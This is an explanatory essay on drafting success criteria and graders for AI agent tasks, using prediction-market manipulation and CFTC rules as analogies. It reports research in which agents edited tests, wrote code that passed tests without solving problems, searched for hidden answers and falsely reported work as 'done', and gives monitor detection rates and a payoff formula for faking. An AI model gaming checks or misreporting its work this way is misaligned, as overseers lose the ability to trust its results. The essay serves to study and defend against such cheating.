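Polymarket tried the second remedy, settling on averages. It announced the change a month after the first version of the paper appeared on 30 June, and switched on 7 August. A week later it lengthened the five-minute contract's averaging window to 60 seconds. The unusual late trading largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the switch, a group of 921 wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later, but hardly by that much. Traders also did not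 adapt by spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

### The American rule against manipulable contracts

American law forbids registered exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". The rule concerns a contract's design, so it applies before anyone has cheated. Exchanges can normally certify that a new contract complies themselves, without waiting for approval. The rule covers Kalshi and Polymarket's American exchange, but not the blockchain exchange where the five-minute contracts trade.

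In 2026 the CFTC's staff explained what the rule means for event contracts. In March they encouraged exchanges to consider which types of contract are easier to manipulate, and singled out bets on injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and fights between players (Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). In July they said that exchanges needed to assess the risk of manipulation separately for each source a contract might settle on (Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts*).

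The September advisory came closest to the Armstrong problem. Staff now presume that a contract is open to manipulation if it depends on whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or physically interacts with someone. The advisory doesn't ban such contracts, but the exchange has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Randall lists four things the staff will consider:

- whether legal or professional duties deter the person from manipulating the result
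- whether others could pressure the person into doing it
- whether independent observers can verify what the person did
- whether the exchange has fitted its surveillance and position limits to that contract

In June the CFTC proposed a rule on contracts about war, terrorism, gaming and some other subjects, which it can prohibit as contrary to the public interest. Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a particular risk of manipulation or a lack of clear and objective resolution criteria would count against a contract. The proposal favoured bets on who wins a game but disfavoured bets on a referee's decision or a single pitch, which one person can arrange far more easily than a final score. The commission approved the final rule on 4 December. Its announcement mentions a new appendix on these contracts but gives no details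 (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)).

Every agent task would fall under the September presumption, because the agent's conduct is supposed to determine the outcome. A task author can't remove that control and wouldn't want to, so she can only make it hard for the agent to change the measurement without doing the work. The staff's last three considerations apply fairly well to agent tasks. The second, for instance, covers a web page with hidden instructions to report success.

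### ImpossibleBench

Because an agent that passes a test may have done the work, it is usually hard to tell how often agents exploit a criterion that can be met without doing it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by giving agents coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. They took problems from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained exercises) and SWE-bench (repairs to real projects), and altered the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, so a test might require code to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, they kept an altered task only if the project's real fix failed its tests.

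The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that satisfied the tests without solving the problem.

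Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions to see what reduced the cheating. The table shows the results for SWE-bench.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported for SWE-bench |
| One submission instead of up to ten | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Pass rate on the original tasks fell from 83% to 80% |
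| An option to stop and call a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 much less | Small loss |
| Tests the agent can read but not edit | Ended gains from editing tests, but not other shortcuts | Little or no loss |
| Hidden tests | Fell almost to zero | Clear loss |

Instructions mattered much more on the shorter exercises. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. The loosest wording required both following the description and passing all the tests, which was impossible, so calling the result cheating is a little harsh. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under another version that left out the demand to pass the tests.

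The option to stop is the "cannot be done" report recommended earlier. Under the strict instructions, agents were already supposed to stop when a test was wrong, but the feedback loop kept prompting them to try again. GPT-5's rate fell sharply once stopping ended the task.

### Rates in newer models

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 are now well over a year old, but newer models also cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell to 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, the same kind of prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. A task author shouldn't assume that a warning will work on a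 model she hasn't tried it on.

Agents cheat much less when they can succeed honestly. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates between 0% and 13.9% across models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated. Its successor's 45.0% cheating rate on impossible problems probably has more to do with the problems than with any decline in the model.

In *TasteVal*, an October 2026 test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, an automated auditor flagged no cheating in the official submissions from four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *TasteVal* (2026) attributes this partly to prompts and tasks designed to prevent cheating. Opus 5.5 made 42 runs, so finding no cases is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 7%, even if the auditor missed nothing.

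*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reported in November that nearly every model given hard coding problems searched for a copy of the answer, even though Gui had removed every copy from the environment. The models did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where such searches succeeded. He counted attempts, whereas *TasteVal* counted submissions, so a model could do badly on one measure and well on the other. A search that finds nothing doesn't affect a score, but it would matter to an owner whose computer holds other people's files.

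### When faking pays

A simple calculation helps to explain why cheating is concentrated in hard and impossible tasks. Let *R* be the reward for passing, *d* the chance that the grader detects a fake, and *P* the penalty if it does. Faking costs the agent *f* in effort and honest work costs *w*. Honest work succeeds with probability *s*. Assume that an undetected fake always passes and that failed honest work earns nothing. Faking then pays better on average when

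(1 − *d*)*R* − *dP* − *f* > *sR* − *w*

Rearranged, faking pays when *d* is less than (*R*(1 − *s*) + *w* − *f*)/(*R* + *P*).

Suppose a developer trains an agent to fix bugs. A pass earns 100 points and a detected fake loses 50. The developer also deducts 10 points for the computing time of a serious attempt and 2 for that of a fake. If the grader detects 40% of fakes, a fake earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 2 = 38 points on average however hard the bug is, while the return on honest work depends on the bug's difficulty.

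| Bug | Chance of an honest fix | Honest work earns | Faking earns | Faking pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80 | 38 | 12% |
| Hard | 30% | 20 | 38 | 52% |
| Impossible | 0% | −10 | 38 | 72% |

The same grader is good enough for easy bugs but rewards cheating on hard ones, so a developer who checks it only on easy bugs would see honest work and conclude that the criterion was safe.

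The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward. The agent may then carry the habit into everyday work that isn't scored, so the formula predicts a finished model's behaviour only roughly. The formula also treats *d* and *f* as independent, although a more elaborate fake usually takes more work to make and is harder to detect.

In his settlement, Santos returned his profits and paid a penalty of about the same size. Ignoring the trading ban and the embarrassment, someone who expected the same settlement if caught would profit on average from the same scheme if the chance of being caught was below 50%.

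### What each defence costs

Writers can block a known shortcut by stating what must not change. The shop could add "Don't change the automatic closing rule, and don't close a ticket without answering the customer." A program can often check such conditions by comparing the settings before and after the task. But the writer has to think of the shortcut first, and a broad ban can lower *s* by blocking honest work. For example, "Change no other file" makes a bug unfixable if its cause is in another file.

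Keeping the checks where the agent can't edit them raises *f*, and in ImpossibleBench it had little downside. But the agent can still write code to suit the tests it can read. Hiding the tests prevents this, but then the agent can't learn about a requirement that the description left out, and correct work may fail. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a compromise in which agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did less well on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This approach requires a second set of tests, which gradually stops being secret if agents keep getting feedback from it.

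A second measure raises *d* only if the shortcut doesn't move both measures. Polymarket's bitcoin price combined many exchanges, but Dai and colleagues found that a push on one could still move the combined price, because traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges closely in line. In the shop, if the agent closed every ticket unread, the number of closed tickets and the average time to close them would both improve. Phoning ten customers would reveal the problem, but it takes about an hour of an employee's time.

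A second, cheaper measure is to have a language model read the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues found that these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In the example above, the agent would gain nothing by faking a fix, even for an impossible bug, if monitors caught cheating at the LiveCodeBench rate, but the SWE-bench rate would be too low to remove the incentive. Monitors may also flag honest work, which somebody then has to review.

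A longer measurement window makes it harder to fake a result temporarily. The shop could count a ticket as closed only if the customer hasn't reopened it within a week. But it would then have to wait a week to learn whether the agent had succeeded, and some customers would reopen tickets for reasons the agent couldn't control. Averaging bitcoin's price has a similar drawback, because a genuine rise in the last ten seconds now counts for only a sixth as much.

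A larger penalty costs the developer nothing directly, but it applies only to fakes that someone catches, so training may favour fakes that are harder to detect.

The right-hand side of the inequality gets less attention. An agent with the right files and permissions is more likely to succeed honestly. If it can also earn credit for showing that a task is impossible, it has an alternative to faking. In the example, a justified "cannot be done" report would have to earn a net of more than 38 points. The grader has to check these reports too, or an agent could earn the credit by giving up on a task it could have done.

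The shop could combine several of these defences:

> By 5 p.m. on Friday, fewer than 50 tickets are open. Don't change the automatic closing rule or block new tickets. A ticket counts as closed only if you answered the customer's question and the customer doesn't reopen it within seven days. Sam will phone ten of these customers, chosen at random, to check. If you can't reach the target this way, stop and tell Sam why.

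This takes a few minutes to write and about an hour of Sam's time, and settling it takes an extra week. That is reasonable for an agent that will answer customers all year, but for a single afternoon's backlog, Sam might do better to read the replies before they go out.

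## Testing a criterion before it is used

Reading a contract's rules is a poor way to predict whether it will end in a dispute. The best language model in Wen and colleagues' test was right only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It flagged 295 of the 1,098 events, but only 186 of those 295 had ended in dispute, and it missed another 363 disputes. Wen and colleagues think that events, not wording, cause most disputes.

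The weakest model's result doesn't fit that reading very well. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, and on a sample this large, a model whose answers were unrelated to the rules would almost always score within three or four points of 50%. GPT-4o's answers were apparently related to something in the text, perhaps the contract's subject rather than its clarity, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them all would have given 60%, the best score in the test. A dispute is also an unreliable sign of a bad rule, because traders challenge premature proposals on well-drafted contracts and ignore bad drafting when the outcome is obvious.

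*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 529,408 settled Polymarket contracts, of which 1,634 (0.31%) were disputed. Its statistical model used only information available at launch, such as the subject, the wording and the named source. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. It is still little help with single contracts. Reviewing the riskiest 5%, about 26,500 contracts, would catch 27% of future disputes, but more than 98% of the contracts reviewed would settle without one.

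To separate the effect of drafting from that of subject matter, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones from the same topic, quarter and type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. In a separate comparison, contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute as those that settled from an automatic feed. Contracts with at least one clause on edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those with none, probably because writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with these clauses, the ones that covered more cases had fewer disputes.

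These are correlations, and a hard question may need sentences that are harder to read. Still, they suggest that wording affects the odds of a dispute, although events decide which contracts end in one. A task author can therefore look for faults worth fixing without having to predict which ones will cause trouble.

### Review by someone else

Some faults are obvious to anyone who reads the criterion. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which describes an automated betting strategy, quotes a Kalshi contract titled "What will be the top AI model this month?" The contract would settle Yes if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on 30 April 2026, but the rule did not specify which ranking to use, and several organisations publish one. The researchers excluded the contract and wrote to Kalshi about contracts like it.

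Metaculus gives its moderators a *Question Approval Checklist* for new questions. The table shows five of its items, each with an equivalent for agents.

| Check | Why Metaculus wants it | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dates are absolute | People may read the question years later | "By 12 March 2027", not "by next Friday" |
| A question about the truth has a fallback source | The named source may not show the true answer | "If the website is down, use the printed catalogue" |
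| Nothing depends on someone saying particular words | People under pressure choose vaguer ones | "The customer has the refund", not "the customer says the matter is closed" |
| The rules don't refer to another question's rules | A link hides details that matter | Copy last month's rules instead of writing "same as last month" |
| The headline claims no more and no less than the rules | Forecasts are better when the two match | The request doesn't promise more than the criterion checks |

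Metaculus's example for the third check is a question on when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. Metaculus advises moderators to get a second or third opinion before approving a question that breaks one of the guidelines. The check on headlines would have caught the problem with Kalshi's student debt market. Human review doesn't catch everything, and Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues.

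### Automatic screening

Bosse and colleagues' question-writing system runs four checks on each draft, each with a separate web-searching agent. The first two agents rate the question's quality and clarity, and a draft must be rated "great", the top rating, on both. The third judges whether an agent could settle the question, and only "very certainly yes" passes. The fourth makes a quick forecast to identify questions with an obvious answer, although Bosse and colleagues kept those because there were so few.

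The agent that checks for ambiguity looks for undefined terms, dates without a time zone, and thresholds that confuse "at least 50%" with "more than 50%". It also considers whether a technicality could settle the question in a way that goes against its intent. Finally, it estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much ten people would agree on the outcome if they saw the question and the source.

About one in ten draft questions remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. A forecaster checked 100 of these and annulled three, which suggests an annulment rate of 3.9%. That is half of Metaculus's rate, but the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Two of the three named sources that didn't publish the required data, the kind of fault that the check on settling questions was meant to catch. Other experts rated 149 of the system's questions and rejected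 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Doubtful wording may be more common than actual failure because the situation that would expose the problem often never arises.

A system that discards nine drafts in ten can set a strict pass mark. Someone with only one task to assign has to fix her draft rather than discard it, so the reasons behind a rating will help her more than the rating itself.

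FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Bosse and colleagues work, also suggests an easier test. Its *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* recommends reading the reasoning behind a forecast. If the forecaster argues about what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose. "Will Waymo expand to London?" would fail this test, because "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger. A task author can do the same by asking the agent for a plan before it starts. If the plan for "tidy up the mailing list" is mostly about what "tidy" covers, the criterion needs work. A confident plan is weaker evidence that the criterion is clear, because agents often resolve an ambiguity without noticing it.

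Models can also audit a task together with its grader. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of them. In one typical fault, the instruction is to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a field that the instruction doesn't mention. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the 56 major findings they checked. An audit of Terminal-Bench 2 with an older model found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently, so a task can still be faulty when an audit finds nothing wrong. Audits are cheap, though. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15.

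Wang and colleagues' auditor found more major faults on nearly every benchmark when it could also read records of agents' attempts. Attempts go wrong in ways that the task's author didn't imagine.

### Checking a rubric against different attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. Its example is an invented request to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a spreadsheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria and looks complete until someone applies it to three different attempts.

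| Attempt | Q3 has a Total column | Each total is the sum of its row | No other sheet modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up each row with a formula | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pastes in the same totals as plain numbers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Uses formulas, but restyles a header on another sheet | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

The first two attempts get the same score, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a monthly figure. The rubric lacks a criterion such as "The totals update when a monthly figure changes." The last attempt shows that a word in the rubric is vague. Changing the criterion to "No values, formulas or formatting have changed on the other sheets" would fix this. Comparing attempts only raises the question of whether pasted numbers are acceptable. The person who asked for the column decides that.

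RubricCraft automates the process. Agents attempt the task, and a grader judges every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. An analyser then looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria that fail good work, and criteria that give every attempt the same verdict. Criteria of the last kind may still be worth keeping, since a ban on deleting data is useful even if every agent obeys it. Another agent rewrites the faulty criteria, and the process repeats.

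Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft's finished rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks. They compared them with plain rubrics that a model wrote for each task from the request and the original spreadsheet, using the same judge for both. Of 312 wrong outputs, the judge passed 29.5% with RubricCraft's rubrics and 42.6% with the plain ones. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepted, the judge failed none with RubricCraft's rubrics and 2.6% with the plain ones.

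Comparing attempts doesn't explain that improvement, because the rubrics in this test came from a single attempt at each task. The first drafts also did about as well as the repaired versions. RubricCraft's writer had an advantage too, because it had access to the differences between the correct spreadsheet and the original.

In a closer test of the idea, Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired the first drafts using attempts from three different models. This changed 20 rubrics that the single-attempt version had left unchanged. Reviewing agents examined 19 of these changes and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be harmful and four neutral. They also found that the benchmark's reference answer was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. Some of the harmful changes made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The method's main weakness is that it can't expose a mistake that appears in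 every attempt.

The judge's evidence needs testing too. The agents had saved their spreadsheets without computed values, so the judge had to calculate the formulas' results itself. When the researchers recalculated the files first, the judge passed about a third fewer wrong outputs and changed its verdict between gradings about half as often.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Cohen's kappa, which Koc and colleagues used to check their judge, can also help test a criterion. Suppose a hotel wants an agent to answer its online reviews, and the criterion is "The reply addresses the guest's main complaint." Before using the criterion, the manager has two employees separately judge whether 20 sample replies meet it.

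| | Ben passes | Ben fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna passes | 12 | 3 |
| Anna fails | 1 | 4 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But Anna passes 75% of the replies and Ben 65%, so they would often agree even if they ignored the replies and gave verdicts at random. Both would pass 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75% of the time and both would fail 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of the time, which makes 57.5% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore:

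(0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53

Now suppose nearly all the sample replies are good. Anna and Ben each pass 18 and never fail the same one. They still agree on 16 of the 20, but chance agreement is now 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11. A sample of easy cases is therefore almost no help in judging whether a criterion is clear. Kappa is also imprecise with only 20 cases, so the manager will learn more by asking Anna and Ben about the four replies they disagreed on.

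Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, found that a single unclear description can account for most of the disagreement. They had four language models design 13 mechanical parts, three times each, by writing code for computer-aided design (CAD) software. A program then measured the parts. When the models had one try and couldn't see the result, they reported "done" in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 attempts (14.1%), the model reported a valid solid as finished, but at least one feature was wrong. These failures are more serious than a design that doesn't build at all, because they are harder to notice.

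The number fell to 5 (3.2%) when agents got the measurements of their part and "done" was not accepted until they had seen the measurements for the final version. It was 14 when agents got the same measurements but could report "done" on code they hadn't measured yet. That difference is just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that feedback helps much less if an agent can skip it at the end.

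To check the program, an engineer judged 81 of the parts without seeing its verdicts. The engineer and the program agreed on 82.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.64, below the researchers' target of 0.8. Ten of the 14 disagreements concerned one L-shaped bracket. Its description gave a base of 60 by 40 mm and an 8 mm wall, but it was unclear whether the wall stood on the base or outside it, so the bracket could be 40 or 48 mm deep. Without the bracket, agreement rose to 93.5% and kappa to 0.87. Excluding a case after seeing the results is normally suspect, but Rodrigues and colleagues report both figures and the cause of the disagreement is clear. Adding "The bracket is 40 mm deep, including the wall" to the description would have prevented it.

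The bracket also made the agents look worse than they were. It accounted for 13 of the 31 wrong parts that agents reported as finished across the main experiments, and the engineer would have accepted nine of those 13.

Before testing any agent, Rodrigues and colleagues confirmed that a correct design for each part passed every check. This showed that the checks accepted good work, but it did not show that they would reject bad work. One model made a plate with holes only 5 mm deep in 8 mm of material, and only a later check on depth caught the error. When the researchers made the checks stricter and regraded 519 attempts, 18 passes became fails and no fail became a pass.

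### Task validity and outcome validity

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both kinds of error. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, organise most of it around two questions:

- **Task validity:** can an agent complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to test?
- **Outcome validity:** does the grader pass the work if, and only if, the agent really completed the task?

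Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. One benchmark's airline tasks include impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the right response is to refuse. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o. It passed the impossible ones because the correct outcome was to leave the airline's records unchanged, which didn't require understanding the ticket rules. A criterion could avoid this problem by also requiring the agent to tell the customer which rule prevents the change.

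Someone who just wants a job done isn't measuring ability, so the first question becomes whether a competent person with the same instructions, files and permissions could do the job. The second question stays the same.

A few trial runs can help to answer both. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for odd patterns, because repeated failure on easy tasks suggests that those tasks are impossible, and success only on hard tasks suggests a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that its pilot runs exposed shortcuts that the final test blocked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of unfair grading. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

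### A short procedure

Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and recommends having a reference solution that passes every grader. These two checks, plus some awkward cases and a deliberately bad attempt, make a procedure short enough for everyday work. Suppose an online shop is about to give an agent the criterion "Every product page has a German version."

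1. **Find two readers who didn't write the criterion.** Have each of them write down, without conferring, what they would expect to see when the work is done and how they would check it.
2. **Invent about five awkward outcomes and have both readers judge them.** A size chart is a picture with English text. A product went on sale yesterday and has no German page. The German page exists, but no menu links to it. The price is still in pounds. The safety notice is in English because the lawyer hasn't approved a translation.
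3. **Give the grader one good and one bad attempt.** The good one is a page that a German-speaking employee translated and checked. The bad one is the English page, saved under the German address.

If the readers disagree, the author should change the wording rather than explain what she meant, because the agent won't have the explanation. If they agree on a verdict she doesn't want, the criterion is clear but measures the wrong thing. If the grader passes the English page, it is probably checking only that a page exists.

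Two readers can also agree by chance. If half of all readers would take a word one way and half the other, two readers will agree half the time, and three will all agree a quarter of the time. Language models are easy to add as readers, but they tend to interpret words the same way as each other, so adding one more person is a better check than adding several more models. For a small job that is easy to undo, the bad attempt alone may be enough, since it takes a minute to make and exposes a grader that would accept almost anything.

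## A task specification rewritten step by step

In this invented example, Nadia manages an online shop and tells a coding agent, "Make the checkout page load faster." With this instruction, the agent could save a hundredth of a second on one visit and report success. Nadia rewrites the instruction by adding one numbered clause at a time and keeping all the earlier ones.

### Seven clauses for the checkout page

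Nadia first has to define "load" and "faster", because an undefined word caused the dispute over the market on Zelenskyy's suit. Currently, 30% of visits take two seconds or longer. An average can be low even when many visits are slow, so she sets a limit on the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of visits load.

> 1. At least 95% of visits to the checkout page take less than 2.0 seconds from the customer's click on "Checkout" until the Pay button works. A visit counts as slow if the customer gives up after 2.0 seconds or more.

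The second sentence counts slow visits because programs calculate percentiles in slightly different ways, and a dashboard that rounds to one decimal shows 1.96 as 2.0. The third is there because a customer who gives up never gets a working Pay button, so the worst visits could be missing from the record.

OpenAI's *Prompting* has a similar example for its coding agent, Codex: "Reduce the time to interactive of the home page to below 1 second." That goal has a measure and a threshold, but the agent could meet it by loading the page once on its own fast machine. Nadia's next clause therefore names a source for the measurement. It also ranks the fallback below the main source, which the rules of the Venezuelan election market did not do.

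> 2. The load times come from the monitoring service's record of real customers' visits. Fill any gap from the shop's own log of the same visits.

Both sources store a time for every visit, so the shop can combine them. A fallback that stored only daily percentiles would not work, because the shop could not calculate the week's percentile from seven daily ones.

The third clause sets separate dates for the result and the evidence, the distinction missing from the contract on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

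> 3. The measurement covers all visits from Monday 15 March to Sunday 21 March 2027, London time. The verdict is due by 5 p.m. on Wednesday 24 March and is based on the evidence available then.

A full week includes both weekday and weekend customers. If Nadia had written "for seven days in March", the agent could have chosen the best of 25 overlapping weeks.

Nadia then lists the limits she can think of, because Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely respect a limit nobody has told them about.

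> 4. Customers can still use discount codes, address lookup, guest checkout and every current payment method. The fraud check still runs on every order. All existing tests pass, and the test files are unchanged.

The fifth clause gives her more to go on than pass or fail.

> 5. The verdict is "met" if clauses 1 to 4 all hold and "not met" if any fails. It is "can't tell" if more than six hours of the week are missing from both records, in which case Nadia picks another week. It is "cannot be done" if you stop by 11 March and show that no change allowed by clause 4 would reach the target.

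For a judge, Nadia picks Ines, who runs the shop's reports and, unlike some of UMA's voters, has nothing riding on the answer.

> 6. Ines decides, using figures she takes from the two records herself. Send her a list of your changes by noon on Monday 22 March. If she is away, Nadia decides.

The last clause covers amendments. Its final sentence rules out the kind of late change that traders accused Polymarket of making in the Strategy market.

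> 7. This is version 1, dated 1 March 2027. Only Nadia can change it, and each new version has a number, a date and a reason. Clauses 1 to 4 can't change once the measurement starts.

### Six outcomes

Before giving the text to the agent, Nadia tries it on six things that could happen.

| Outcome | Verdict under version 1 | Verdict after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor fails for two days | Whatever the combined records show | The same |
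| Traffic halves, and the page gets faster | Met | Can't tell |
| The agent removes the estimated delivery date | Met | Not met |
| Another team's new servers cause the gain | Met | Met |
| The page is fast only on a test server | Not met | Not met, unless the shop held up the release |
| The page reaches the target a day late | Not met | Not met, but the change stays |

**The monitor fails.** Suppose the monitor records 20,000 visits over five days, and 4.2% of them are slow. The log has another 8,000 visits from the two missing days, and 8% of those are slow. In total, 1,480 of 28,000 visits are slow, or 5.3%, so the verdict is "not met". If Ines had ignored the gap, she would have passed the work based on the 4.2% figure. Heavy traffic can both slow a page and crash its monitor, so the missing days may well be the slowest.

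**Traffic halves.** With fewer customers, the servers have less to do, and the page may reach the target without any work from the agent. It would slow down again when the customers came back. The page normally gets 28,000 visits a week, so Nadia requires at least 20,000 for a pass. If the page is too slow even with half the traffic, the verdict is still "not met".

**The agent removes a feature.** Clause 4 lists the features the agent must keep. It includes discount codes, but Nadia forgot the estimated delivery date, so the agent could remove it. A longer list would probably omit something else, so she replaces the list with a general rule and a screen recording of the page as it was on 1 March. She also tells the agent to ask before removing anything, in case a rarely used feature is causing most of the delay.

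**Another team causes the gain.** The shop moves to faster servers on 10 March, and the page meets the target regardless of what the agent did. Nadia wants customers to stop giving up at the checkout, so "met" is the right verdict. Ines couldn't know that from version 1, which doesn't state a purpose, so Nadia adds one. If Nadia were comparing agents or paying by results, she would need to isolate the agent's contribution, for example by still showing the old page to a random tenth of customers during the same week. Both pages would benefit from the new servers, so a difference between them would be good evidence of what the agent's change achieved.

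**The page is fast only on a test server.** Clause 2 counts only real customers' visits, so the result is clearly "not met". But the agent may not have had permission to put its change on the live page, and version 1 doesn't name anyone who can. Nadia gives Owen, an engineer, a deadline for doing this. If he misses it, the measurement is delayed by a week.

**The page is a day late.** Suppose the agent sends Owen its change late, and it goes live on Monday night. On Monday 30% of visits are slow, and on each of the other six days 2% are. With equal traffic every day, 6% of the week's visits are slow, so the week fails, although the seven days starting on Tuesday would have passed. If only 20% of Monday's visits had been slow, the week would have passed at 4.6%, because the other six days would have brought the average down enough. If Nadia can't accept a passing week that includes a day like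 that, she should set the limit for each day separately.

A late report is a different matter. If the monitor publishes Sunday's figures on Tuesday, Ines can still use them.

Nadia may be delighted with a page that became fast on Tuesday. She can keep the improvement without changing the verdict, but version 1 doesn't tell the agent what to do with a useful change after a "not met", and it might undo its work. The repaired text covers this too:

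> The aim is a fast page for customers, whoever makes it fast.
>
> 1. On at least 95% of visits to the checkout page, the Pay button works less than 2.0 seconds after the customer clicks "Checkout". A visit counts as slow if the customer gives up after 2.0 seconds or more.
> 2. The load times come from the monitoring service's record of real customers' visits. Fill any gap from the shop's own log of the same visits.
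> 3. Send your change to Owen by 5 p.m. on Thursday 11 March. He will release it by 5 p.m. on Friday 12 March or explain why not. If he does neither, every later date is postponed by a week. The measurement covers all visits from Monday 15 March to Sunday 21 March 2027, London time. The verdict is due by 5 p.m. on Wednesday 24 March and uses the evidence available then.
> 4. Customers can see and do everything on the page that they could on 1 March, as shown in Nadia's screen recording from that day. Ask her before removing anything. The fraud check still runs on every order. All existing tests pass, and the test files are unchanged.
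> 5. The verdict is "met" if clauses 1 to 4 hold and "not met" if any of them doesn't. It is "can't tell" if more than six hours of the week are missing from both records, or if the page would pass but had fewer than 20,000 visits. Nadia then picks another week. It is "cannot be done" if you stop by 11 March and show that no change allowed by clause 4 would reach the target.
> 6. Ines decides, using figures she takes from the two records herself. Send her a list of your changes by noon on Monday 22 March. If she is away, Nadia decides. Whatever the verdict, leave released changes in place unless Nadia asks you to undo them.
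> 7. This is version 2, dated 2 March 2027. It adds cases that version 1 missed. Only Nadia can change it, and each new version has a number, a date and a reason. Clauses 1 to 4 can't change once the measurement starts.

### A research memo

Some tasks have no numerical target. Nadia's next request, also invented, is "Write a good memo on whether we should offer same-day delivery." She can replace "good" with several yes-or-no questions and name the person who will answer them.

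Nowicki and Bhat (2026) show how much such questions can change the result. Their tutorial, *Outcomes*, covers an Anthropic service in which a second model grades an agent's work against a rubric. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, covering seven topics. One topic was described only as "named-operator economics". For this, the rubric required the profit or loss of a particular charging company, cited to that company's annual or quarterly report.

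The grader rejected the first draft, partly because it cited a news article for the company's loss. The second draft cited the securities regulator's website, but the document was a press release the company had filed there, so the grader rejected that draft too. It accepted the third, 13 minutes after the run began. Nowicki and Bhat point out that all three drafts would have passed under the original task.

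Their agent received the list of topics but not the rubric, so it had to fail to learn what kind of source it needed. Nowicki and Bhat acknowledge that showing the writer the rubric helps. There is little reason to hide it for an ordinary memo.

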